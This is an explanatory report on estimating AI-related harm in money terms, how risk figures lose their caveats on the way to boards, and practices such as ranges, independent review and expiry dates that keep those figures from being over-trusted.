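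Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in a limit on harm itself. It can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that a company doesn't tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. It commits the company to act on a risk estimate instead of only recording it. It also lets developers choose their safeguards, which matters when the technology changes quickly. Capability thresholds lack these advantages if nobody has worked out how much harm each capability would cause. Koessler and colleagues note that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a disaster, but not how likely that is.

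But they don't want the estimate to decide a release by itself, because it is so unreliable and the company has a reason to understate it. Suppose a developer's limit is $1bn of extra expected damage a year, and its first estimate for a finished model is $1.3bn. If the developer then assumes there are a quarter fewer criminal groups, the estimate drops to $975m and the release can go ahead. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the original assumption was better.

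They would therefore use the limit earlier, to help set capability thresholds. In a made-up example, analysts estimate that AI would add $50m of damage a year if it could help amateurs with simple attacks, $400m if it could find new software flaws, and $3bn if it could run whole attacks alone. With a $1bn limit, the developer would require stronger safeguards before a model could run attacks alone. If it thought the true damage might be three times the estimates, it would require those safeguards once a model could find new software flaws. Evaluators would then test what each model can do, without estimating the damage again at every release.

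This arrangement reduces the temptation to adjust the figure, because the developer makes the estimate before a particular product is waiting for approval. It does not make the estimate more accurate. A threshold based on a bad estimate could stay in place for years, and directors might forget that it was based on an estimate.

Jackson and colleagues, who include researchers from SaferAI and the University of California, Berkeley, put more emphasis on making harm measurable. They argue that without rigorous quantitative methods, regulators must rely on verbal descriptions and a mixture of competing approaches. A description of how an AI-assisted attack might unfold does not show whether the risk exceeds a limit or which safeguard should come first. To address this, they compare scenario models like those of Murray and colleagues with Bayesian networks, which link the causes of harm through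 conditional probabilities and update the result as evidence arrives.

A small invented network shows the appeal. Suppose analysts put the chance that a new model gives criminals serious help at 20 per cent. With that help, the yearly chance of a $1bn attack is 5 per cent, and without it 1 per cent, so the overall chance is 1.8 per cent. The developer then runs a test that detects serious help 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 30 per cent of the time. If the test flags the model, the chance that it gives serious help rises to 43 per cent and the yearly chance of an attack to 2.7 per cent. If the limit is 2.5 per cent, the model now exceeds it, and a regulator can trace the increase to the test result.

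The regulator can also see how easily the result could change. If the test gives false alarms 40 per cent of the time instead of 30, the chance of an attack is 2.4 per cent and the model stays under the limit. A real network would contain many such numbers, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to supply reliable ones. They also name the Reactor Safety Study as a particular inspiration, but warn that its methods assume analysts can list the possible failures in advance. It is reasonable to assume this for a reactor, but listing the failures is much harder for an AI system that people can use for almost anything.

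The two groups disagree less about the goal than about how soon estimates should be binding. The nuclear record supports Koessler and colleagues on that point. A regulator needs to trust the total risk estimate to enforce a strict limit on harm, and the NRC withdrew its support for that part of the reactor study. But the same record also supports building the models now, because the fault trees drew attention to small leaks while the total was still in dispute.

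British nuclear regulation relies less on precise estimates by using two risk limits instead of one. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In industries that use this approach, a company whose risk falls between the limits must usually keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. An estimate of one in 100,000 can therefore be wrong by almost a factor of ten in either direction without changing what the company has to do.

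Even a band that wide could be too narrow for AI estimates. The superforecasters' interval for damage from a large computer worm ran from $110m to $7.8bn a year, a factor of about 70, so it would fit between two such lines only if it fell almost exactly in the middle. An AI regulator who adopted the British design would probably find that the estimates for most of the dangerous models fell in the middle band or crossed one of its edges. Koessler and colleagues suggest requirements that would suit such cases, including deeper external testing and notifying a regulator, who may have the power to veto the release.

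## Why do caveats disappear before a figure reaches the decision?

Directors and regulators rarely open the model behind a risk figure. They usually read a line copied from a summary of a report. The data-leak example shows how caveats can be lost along the way. The documents below are invented, but the figures come from the earlier calculations.

| Document | Wording | What the writer left out |
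|---|---|---|
| Analysts' model | 0.2 leaks a year, perhaps 0.05 to 0.8. Expected annual loss $1.1m, perhaps $0.3m to $4.3m. Excludes customers' losses. Estimated in March, to compare safeguards. | – |
| Technical report | "March estimate, for comparing safeguards: $1.1m a year (range $0.3m to $4.3m), excluding customers' losses" | Two engineers agreed on the 0.2 in a meeting |
| Summary | "In March we put the loss at about $1.1m a year, subject to uncertainty" | The range, the customers and the purpose |
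| Slide | "AI data leak: $1.1m a year (March)" | Any hint of doubt |
| Dashboard | "AI data leak: $1.1m a year" | The date |
| Minutes | "The board noted that the company's exposure to AI leaks is $1.1m" | That this is an estimate, and a yearly one |

Each of these edits is reasonable on its own. The person writing the summary knows that the range is in the report, and six numbers would clutter a slide. But whoever makes the slide may have read only the summary, in which case they can't restore the range. If each of the five writers after the analysts keeps a given caveat four times out of five, the caveat reaches the minutes about one time in three, while the $1.1m figure always does.

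Caveats are even more likely to disappear when a dashboard adds its risks into one total. Ten figures may each leave out different losses, and no short note can explain what their sum covers.

The most harmful cut here is in the summary, which replaces the analysts' range with "subject to uncertainty," a phrase that could apply to any purchase. The $400,000 safeguard pays for itself only above about 0.15 leaks a year. That rate is inside the analysts' range, so a director who saw the range would know that the purchase might be a mistake.

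### What happened to SaferAI's warning

In the executive summary of their cyberattack report, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Where the results begin, they add that these are illustrative and that readers shouldn't treat them as a forecast. The abstract, the part most databases reproduce, has neither warning. There they mention only "significant uncertainty", and they list helping AI developers to make "more informed deployment decisions" among their aims. Someone who reads only the abstract won't learn that Murray and colleagues think it is too early to use the numbers for that purpose.

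SaferAI kept the warning when it presented the work online to a wider audience. It admitted that nobody had yet checked the models against real incidents, and at the end, after the charts, it asked readers not to base decisions directly on the estimates without further validation.

Those charts also show median yearly damage, whereas the report compares means. In the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, a few very high values pull the mean above three-quarters of the simulated results, so the median is lower. A reader who missed this change of measure could think that SaferAI had reduced its estimate.

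So the warning did reach the public, although this was an easy test because SaferAI wrote both versions. The date of a finding may be easier to lose. Murray and colleagues use "state of the art" to mean the AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55 per cent of the Cybench puzzles. Anthropic previewed the far more capable Claude Mythos six months later. A slide made today might correctly copy the finding as "state-of-the-art AI raises expected damage in seven of nine scenarios", but the board would apply it to today's AI.

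### From 600 breached companies to one company's exposure

Figures change more when strangers reuse them. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach in the previous year. Its researchers interviewed people who knew about each breach and its costs. They excluded very small and very large breaches, and the largest they included involved 113,620 records. IBM warns that nobody can calculate margins of error, because the sampling wasn't scientific, and that extrapolating costs instead of using actual cost data may have introduced bias.

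Twenty per cent of the organisations said they had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, which means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. Breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none.

Nakash (2026), in *How Much Does Shadow AI Actually Cost Your Organization Annually?*, multiplies the two figures to get $134,000 of "annualized exposure". But the 20 per cent is a share of organisations that had already had a breach, not a company's chance of having one this year, so the formula assumes that the company has a breach every year.

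Suppose a company's real chance of a breach is 5 per cent a year. Its chance of one involving shadow AI is then 1 per cent, and the extra $670,000 adds an expected $6,700 a year, a twentieth of Nakash's figure. If shadow AI causes breaches that would not otherwise happen, the relevant figure is their full cost, which VentureBeat (2025) reports as $4.63m on average, giving $46,300 a year. Removing shadow AI may not save even the $670,000, because organisations with a lot of unapproved AI may be careless in other ways that also make breaches expensive.

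Nakash also wrongly gives the global average for all breaches as $4.63m, when it was $4.44m. Nakash then adds the $670,000 for shadow AI, which the $4.63m already includes.

A second article, *How to Quantify Shadow AI Risk in Dollar Terms for Your CFO* (Nakash, 2026), gives security chiefs a script for asking the finance chief for money. It describes the script as containing "Verified numbers" and presents the $670,000 as money that organisations have already paid. Neither article mentions that the sample was unscientific or that the costs were extrapolated. The first article lists eight references, but six are either IBM's report, which is listed twice, or articles about it.

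Other writers made simpler mistakes with the same research:

- VentureBeat calls $4.63m nearly 16 per cent more than the $4.44m average. It is about 4 per cent more.
- IBM (2026) put the average breach at $4.99m and the average AI-enabled malicious breach at $6m. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives $6m as the average for all breaches, although it does keep the details of the sample.
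- Data Science & Engineering Experts' *The CFO's Guide to AI Security Budgeting* (2026) puts the 2025 average at about $4.9m, which is close to the 2024 figure of $4.88m.

That last guide also shows that a writer can keep a caveat without helping the reader much. Its formula multiplies a company's revenue by its yearly chance of a breach and by an "AI dependency factor" between 0 and 1. A company with $25m of revenue, a 10 per cent chance and a factor of 0.4 has an exposure of $1m, which Data Science & Engineering Experts properly call an order-of-magnitude number. But the formula implies that one breach would cost the company $10m, or 40 per cent of its revenue. That is twice the average breach cost the guide quotes, and a finance chief would have to work backwards from the $1m to notice.

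The consultancy EY's loss figure reaches finance chiefs with even less context. EY's *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?* reports that 98 per cent of surveyed companies had losses linked to AI risks, with an estimated average of $4.9m. The article doesn't give the number of companies, how EY chose them or the period the losses cover, so readers can't calculate a yearly loss from it. Its examples of losses include spending on pilot projects that didn't scale, which many companies would call a failed investment. A director who saw EY's $4.9m beside a breach cost of $4.9m might think the two studies confirmed each other, although they measured different things.

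### The warnings left out of the Iraq dossier

In an example from intelligence rather than AI, investigators could compare Britain's secret papers on Iraqi weapons with the case the government published in 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had warned in March that year that its information on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy". On 9 September it wrote that intelligence remained limited and that much of its paper rested on judgement. Two weeks later the government published a dossier based on the committee's work, without those warnings. The prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". After the invasion, searchers found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

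In his official 2004 review of the intelligence, Lord Butler called the loss of the warnings a serious weakness. The later Iraq Inquiry quotes the review at length in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. Butler's team found that the dossier's claims went to the "outer limits of the intelligence available" but not beyond them, and found no evidence of deliberate distortion. Readers could still think the evidence was stronger than it was, because the dossier left out, for example, the committee's uncertainty about Iraq's stocks of nerve agent ingredients.

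The problem began in the committee's own papers, where the warnings were in the body, not among the key judgements at the front. Experienced officials would have seen them and allowed for them, but the public had only the dossier. After the review, the committee began putting a box on the front page about the strengths and weaknesses of its evidence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*.

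Butler's team thought the language of the dossier's opening chapter, on the role of intelligence, might have obscured the limits of the evidence instead of making them clear. The dossier explained that the government had to protect its sources and couldn't publish everything, which could suggest that it had better evidence in secret. Companies that keep a risk model private may likewise get credit for evidence they don't have. IBM, for example, describes its costing method as "confidential and proprietary".

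The committee also lost track of what some estimates were for. It sometimes assumed the worst about Iraq's weapons, which made sense when commanders were deciding how to protect their troops. Later papers tended to repeat the estimates without making clear that they were worst cases, so a planning assumption could turn into a general belief. The same could happen if an AI developer makes a deliberately high estimate for a safety threshold and its finance team later copies it into a budget as the expected loss. The company would then spend too much on that risk.

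### Who drops the caveats, and why

These cases help separate the reasons caveats get lost, but they can't show how often this happens, because people mostly trace a figure after something has gone wrong.

Lack of space or time is the most innocent reason for dropping caveats, and it explains their absence from slides and two-minute agenda items well enough. It doesn't explain why they are missing from Nakash's articles, which discuss the $670,000 at length, or from SaferAI's abstract, which had room for a one-line warning.

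Some readers also want a single number. A finance department has to enter one sum in a budget, and a board has to approve or reject a purchase. EY describes finance chiefs as short of time, not information. These are good reasons to put one number first, but the range can stay on the page behind it.

Fear of seeming unsure is harder to document, since few people put it in writing. Nakash comes close by telling security chiefs that "approximately 500" unapproved tools carries less weight than "487", and that budgets depend on "the precision of the underlying numbers". Software can count tools exactly, but Nakash's sample sentence attaches a modelled dollar exposure to the count, and a finance chief may assume that the dollar figure is just as exact. Data Science & Engineering Experts also sell something, yet they called their result rough, so vendors don't all believe that admitting doubt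 loses the sale.

Some people also gain from a firm figure. Reco, the company Nakash co-founded, sells monitoring that a large exposure helps to justify. Security teams benefit too, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) calls IBM's study the one they "quietly use to justify next year's budget".

Most of the mistakes with IBM's figures make breaches look more expensive, which suits security vendors, but self-interest doesn't explain them all. Two of these mistakes come from news outlets with no security product to sell in the story, and one of Nakash's other mistakes hurts Reco's own case. IBM found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security paid $1.9m less per breach. Nakash understates this as $1.76m, then gives roughly $1.9m further down the same page. Carelessness explains that error better than self-interest does. The cause matters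 because a longer slide would give a hurried analyst room for the range but wouldn't make a vendor include it.

### Would anyone have read them?

People who cut caveats can reply that boards ignore long ones anyway, and that authors often write them to protect themselves. Both points are partly true. IBM lists seven limitations near the end of its report without estimating the size of any of them, so a finance chief who read all seven still couldn't tell whether $4.44m should be $3m or $6m. Officials repeated the most reassuring comparisons in the summary of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study despite the notes under its graphs. The experiment with national security officials can't show whether its warning had any effect, because everyone in it read the same one.

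But a caveat can be short and still rule out a specific mistake. "Of companies that had already had a breach" is eight words, and keeping them beside the 20 per cent would have made it hard to use that figure as a yearly probability. IBM also warns readers not to use its cost per record to price a breach of millions of records. Someone who ignored this could multiply $160 per customer record by 10 million records and tell a board to expect a loss of $1.6bn.

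When deciding whether to keep a caveat, it is more useful to ask whether it might change a reader's decision than why the author included it. SaferAI's warning would protect its researchers if a company relied on their numbers and lost money, but it is also good advice. "The safeguard pays only if leaks happen more than once every seven years" could change a director's vote. "Significant uncertainty" probably wouldn't, since it applies to almost any forecast, yet that is the caveat SaferAI's abstract included.

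## Which practices keep a risk figure from being over-trusted?

Researchers have tested a few ways to keep people from over-trusting a figure in experiments, such as printing a range beside it or warning estimators that they are probably overconfident. The participants were members of the public and national security officials, so the results may not apply to boards. Banks have used other practices for years, including independent review of their models, but long use doesn't prove that they work. The evidence for the remaining practices, such as assumptions registers and expiry dates, is mainly expert advice and cases where something went wrong.

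### Ranges, rounding and bad years

Analysts may leave out a range because they fear that readers will trust them less if they admit doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. People who read about the uncertainty saw the figures as less certain, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers.

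That is reassuring for an analyst who fears losing readers' trust, but less so for anyone worried about over-trust, because trust in a figure that is little better than a guess ought to fall a lot. These experiments also measured trust rather than decisions, so they can't show whether people use a range or just act on its middle number.

A range also needs a label saying which uncertainties it covers. The data-leak range of $0.3m to $4.3m covers only uncertainty about how often leaks happen. If leaks happen 0.8 times a year and the worst ones cost as much as the second analyst estimated, the expected annual loss is about $17m. That is about four times the top of the range, which a director could mistake for the highest plausible figure.

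Wide ranges also let each side quote the end it likes. A manager who wants the AI assistant can cite $0.3m, and the security team can cite $4.3m. Printing the leak rate at which the decision changes, about one every seven years, lets them debate whether leaks will be more frequent than that.

Rounding is the easiest fix. The leak rate of 0.2 has one significant figure, so under The Open Group's rule the $1.1m should read "about $1m". Analysts should round only what they display, because rounding earlier can change the answer. Ten risks of $1.4m add up to $14m, but to only $10m if someone first rounds each to the nearest million. Rounding doesn't help if the figure is wrong by a factor of four.

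A few points from the loss exceedance curve would show directors how likely large losses are, which the average does not. They can compare "a 1 in 100 chance of losing more than $20m in a year" with the company's cash or its insurance cover. But analysts know least about the far end of the curve. With the second analyst's cost estimates, the chance of losing more than $20m rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. The dashboard should show both values, because a single curve would hide that disagreement.

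### Which assumption moves the result most

Analysts can vary one assumption at a time and report which one changes the result most. Moving the leak rate from the bottom to the top of the analysts' range multiplies the expected annual loss by 16, while adopting the second analyst's costs multiplies it by four, so the company would do better to check the leak rate first. Jackson and colleagues point out that an error in an input matters less if varying that input widely barely changes the result.

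This test can mislead because it changes one assumption at a time, so it misses the $17m that results when both are high. The ranking also depends on the ranges that the analysts supply. If they are overconfident about costs, they will give costs too narrow a range, and costs will rank lower than they should. The test also can't rank a scenario that nobody put in the model.

### Saying how firm the evidence is

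An analyst might give a candidate a 50 per cent chance of winning an election because careful polling shows a tie, or because the analyst hasn't looked at the race. The probability is the same, but the first estimate has a much better basis. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, split that basis into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with more study.

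The researchers tested whether decision-makers react to each part. In August 2016, 223 officials at the US National War College read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the rescue plan, analysts gave a 60 or 75 per cent chance that the hostages were at the site. The analysts also said whether they had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed slightly or significantly, and whether more investigation could change their view. The researchers varied each of these statements at random.

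All three statements affected the officials' answers. Officials backed a plan more when analysts agreed and when more study was unlikely to change the estimate. The effect of reliable evidence on their support just missed statistical significance. The reliability of the evidence mattered most when officials judged how hard the decision would be to defend in public.

Their willingness to wait, on a seven-point scale, shows how the statements worked together:

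| | More study could change the estimate | More study probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement made officials want to wait when more study probably couldn't help, but made little difference when it could. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to take account of both the disagreement and whether more study could help. It could also be a drawback of admitting disagreement, since a board might delay a worthwhile safeguard while waiting for an answer that isn't coming.

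In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on the same three scales. They gave a forecast the same rating on all three scales only 17 per cent of the time, and their ratings differed between questions in consistent ways. Untrained people can therefore distinguish between the scales. But an analyst can report strong evidence and still be wrong, and the experiment didn't test whether the more confident forecasts were more accurate.

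In the first experiment, every official read a version of each of the three statements, so the results show that officials use the information, but not that they decide better with it than without it. For a dashboard, three short statements would still be more useful than "low confidence", which could mean that the evidence is thin, that the analysts disagree, or that next month's test may overturn the assessment, and a director should respond differently to each.

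### Two minutes of training

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, also studied the people who make estimates, analysing 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

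Statements that officials rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

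Before answering, some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading about overconfidence. They saw a chart of how overconfident earlier participants had been and learned that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). They would still have done better by answering "50 per cent" every time, which scores 0.250, but the training closed about two-fifths of the gap to that score. Greater caution accounted for 91 per cent of the improvement.

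The training costs almost nothing, so a company could reasonably give it to everyone who supplies an estimate. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, because each official took only one survey. The study also didn't test groups, which can make individual errors smaller or larger.

Analysts can also be too cautious. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. A warning against overconfidence might have made their forecasts worse. In a dollar model, caution also raises the figure without new evidence. For example, lower confidence in the range of leak costs raised the expected annual loss from $1.1m to $4.7m. A company should therefore score its analysts' short-term predictions, such as how many risky requests the filter will block next month, before telling them to widen their ranges.

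The wording of a question can also bias experts' estimates. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. A modeller could reveal this bias by asking half the experts for the chance that a leak costs more than $20m and the other half for the chance that it costs less. However, this would require more experts than many companies can find.

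### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors have published guidance on how banks should check their models and limit their use. In April 2026, three US agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It replaced guidance from 2011, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the UK, the main document is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024.

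| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Those with more than $30bn in assets | Those with permission to set capital using their own models |
| What happens if a bank ignores it | No criticism from supervisors for that alone | Banks must assess themselves every year and plan how to fix any gaps |
| Expert judgement | Comparing results with outcomes helps to test it | The definition of a model includes inputs based on it |
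| Reviewers | Rigour matters more than where they sit in the organisation | They report to different managers from the people who build models |
| Directors | No specific duties | They challenge the most important models and understand their limits |

US supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The UK rules are stricter, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarified that a bank has 12 months to meet them after it gets permission to use its own models.

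The US guidance would probably cover only part of the data-leak model. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, such as multiplying 0.2 leaks by $5.3m, but the simulation would probably count as a model, even though both depend on the same guess. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover the simulated experts that Murray and colleagues used to supply estimates, though it could still cover a statistical model of losses from an AI assistant.

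In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and AI agents, which it now calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. Newsroom America describes the framework as a resource for examiners, not new expectations for banks. The framework starts with a system's purpose and what it is allowed to do, and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need stronger controls than an advanced one that only drafts documents.

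The more that depends on a risk figure, the more closely it should be reviewed. A rough estimate that supports a $400,000 purchase needs only a light review. An AI developer that uses an estimate to decide whether a model is safe to release should have outsiders examine that estimate in detail.

Stating what a risk figure may be used for can help keep it from being over-trusted. The Federal Reserve warns that even an accurate model can be dangerous if people misuse it, and that using a model for a new purpose calls for more analysis. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants banks to record a model's intended use next to its actual use. Such a record would show, for example, that a finance team had copied a deliberately high safety estimate into its budget. The practice fails if nobody checks the record, or if the permitted use is as vague as "to inform decisions".

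### Review when there are few outcomes to check

In their 2011 guidance, US supervisors call good review "effective challenge". Reviewers need to understand the model, be independent of the people who built it, and have enough influence to get it changed. Nine months later, JPMorgan's own reviewers approved a new model that halved its trading office's VaR. The case shows that a company can have reviewers and still get a bad model, though one early failure doesn't show that the guidance was useless.

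Two UK requirements would make such changes easier to see. When a bank makes a major change to a model, it should compare the results from before and after the change with what happened. When managers adjust a result because they think the model misses something, the bank should report the result with and without the adjustment. A JPMorgan report that followed these rules would have shown both $132m and $66m, so directors who still chose the lower figure would have known about the higher one.

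Jackson and colleagues go further on independence, advising that an organisation should not sell services to the builders of a risk model and later audit that model. They also suggest studying whether to assign reviewers at random. Formal independence probably matters more for AI risk than for trading risk, because later losses are less likely to expose a biased reviewer. The US agencies are right, though, that a separate department doesn't guarantee a rigorous review.

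Independent review costs money, and outside reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do. At a small company, everyone able to review a model may have helped build it. Developers may also withhold details that could help attackers. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported sharing broad findings widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies, which would require the public to trust those bodies.

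Reviewers can test parts of a risk model even when they can't test its overall estimate. Suppose the data-leak model assumes ten risky requests a year and a filter that misses 2 per cent of them. A reviewer could send the filter 500 realistic test requests. If it missed 30, or 6 per cent, the estimate would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 leaks a year, and the expected annual loss would rise to about $3.2m. Jackson and colleagues propose similar checks for AI misuse, comparing a risk model's assumptions with the results of trials in which novices attempt a task with AI. The value of such tests depends on how closely they resemble real attacks, and they can't show how much a leak would cost.

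### Several models, and a record of why they differ

A company can also build more than one model of the same risk. The three cost curves already tried for the data leak gave $0.9m, $1.1m and $4.2m a year. Their average, about $2.1m, matches none of them and hides why they disagree. Showing all three and explaining that they differ mostly on the worst leaks would be more useful.

Jackson and colleagues think that the field will need several models and that agreement between models built on different assumptions is a reason for more confidence. But three models that use the same cost survey will give similar figures even if the survey is wrong. Modellers of AI catastrophes also have no record of which models have predicted well, which weather forecasters can use to decide how much weight to give each model. Extra models take up scarce experts' time and give a manager more low figures to choose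 from. Before seeing the results, the company should decide which models it will show.

An assumptions register makes these differences easier to trace. It lists each input with the person responsible for it, the evidence behind it, and how strong that evidence is. For the leak rate, it might read "0.2 a year; two engineers' judgement; no leaks recorded". When the assistant gets a new filter, the person responsible can see which figures to revisit. Under the UK guidance, banks should keep a similar record of their models' assumptions, limitations and reviews. A register can easily become a long document that people fill in once and never open again, so a company may do better to track the five assumptions that matter most than all 50.

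Workshop participants thought risk figures should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. Triggers might include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a test that disproves an assumption. For example, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos three months after the close of the survey in which Halstead and Righetti collected worm forecasts. An annual review could have left the old forecasts in use for most of another year.

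If a company must update its risk figure after any "significant" change, a manager who expects bad news can argue that the change wasn't significant. A measurable trigger, such as "the assistant gains access to another customer database", is harder to dispute. Capable AI models appear every few months, so updates could also come due faster than a small team can produce new estimates. The team can at least mark the old figure as out of date on the day a trigger occurs.

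### Asking directors before they see the figure

Separate estimates can reveal disagreement that one agreed figure would hide. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount that in 2011 President Obama asked advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 per cent, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team was relying on its recent successes, while he was wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistakes over Iraq's weapons.

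A board could have each director privately write down a range for the yearly loss before the papers arrive. If the guesses run from $100,000 to $10m, the chair learns how much the directors disagree. A director who wrote $10m and then sees "about $1m" in the papers also has a reason to ask what the analysts left out.

Boards can ask directors to write down their own estimate of a risk before they see the analysts' figure. The case for this practice comes from research on anchoring, not from trials with boards. It may only replace the analysts' anchor with the director's own, and it comes too late if a vendor has already mentioned a number. Directors' guesses about data leaks also contain little information, so averaging them with the analysts' estimate would probably make that estimate less accurate. Collecting the guesses anonymously would reduce embarrassment. The exercise takes too long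 for a two-minute agenda item, so boards should save it for large decisions.

### The $1.1m entry, redesigned

The original line read "AI assistant leaks customer data: $1.1m a year". The version below uses the same made-up estimates, with invented details for the test, owner and dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy a safeguard for $400,000 a year that should halve the leaks. Not for setting insurance cover or judging harm to the public |
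| Estimate | About $1m a year on average, if a leak happens once every five years. Most years cost nothing |
| Range | $0.3m to $4m a year, from doubt about the leak rate alone |
| Bad year | 1 in 100 chance of losing more than $20m, or 4 in 100 on the second analyst's costs |
| Main assumption | The leak rate. The safeguard pays for itself if leaks happen more than once every seven years |
| Evidence | Two engineers' judgement, with no recorded leaks. Analysts disagree about the worst costs. A six-week test of the filter could change the leak rate |
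| Left out | Customers' own losses, perhaps $1m a year, and any kind of leak nobody thought of |
| Owner and reviewer | Head of data protection; reviewed by the finance risk team |
| Expires | 30 September, or earlier if there is a leak, a new AI model or access to more data |

A director can now see that the purchase depends on the leak rate. If the analysts' uncertainty about that rate follows the lognormal curve used earlier, there is roughly a 60 per cent chance that leaks are frequent enough for the safeguard to pay for itself. It is still worth buying on average, because it would save far more than it costs if leaks are common. The director might ask for the six-week test before buying, if the company can accept the risk in the meantime.

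The redesigned entry is much longer, and few directors would read all 180 boxes needed to cover twenty risks. The full version belongs beside the decision it supports, with a shorter line on the main dashboard: "AI data leak: about $1m a year, could be $0.3m to $4m, excludes customers' losses, expires 30 September." Because the caveats are in the same line as the figure, someone copying it into a slide would have to delete them deliberately.

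Staff could also fill in the fields without thinking, for example by writing "expert judgement" under evidence for every risk. The reviewer should send back any answer that would fit another risk equally well.

The dashboard needs a rule for what happens when the figure expires. If the software deletes the figure, the leak will count as zero in the company's total, as UBS's mortgage positions did after the bank removed them from its daily VaR. The dashboard should keep the last range, mark it as expired and stop anyone from using it to approve a purchase until the owner updates it.
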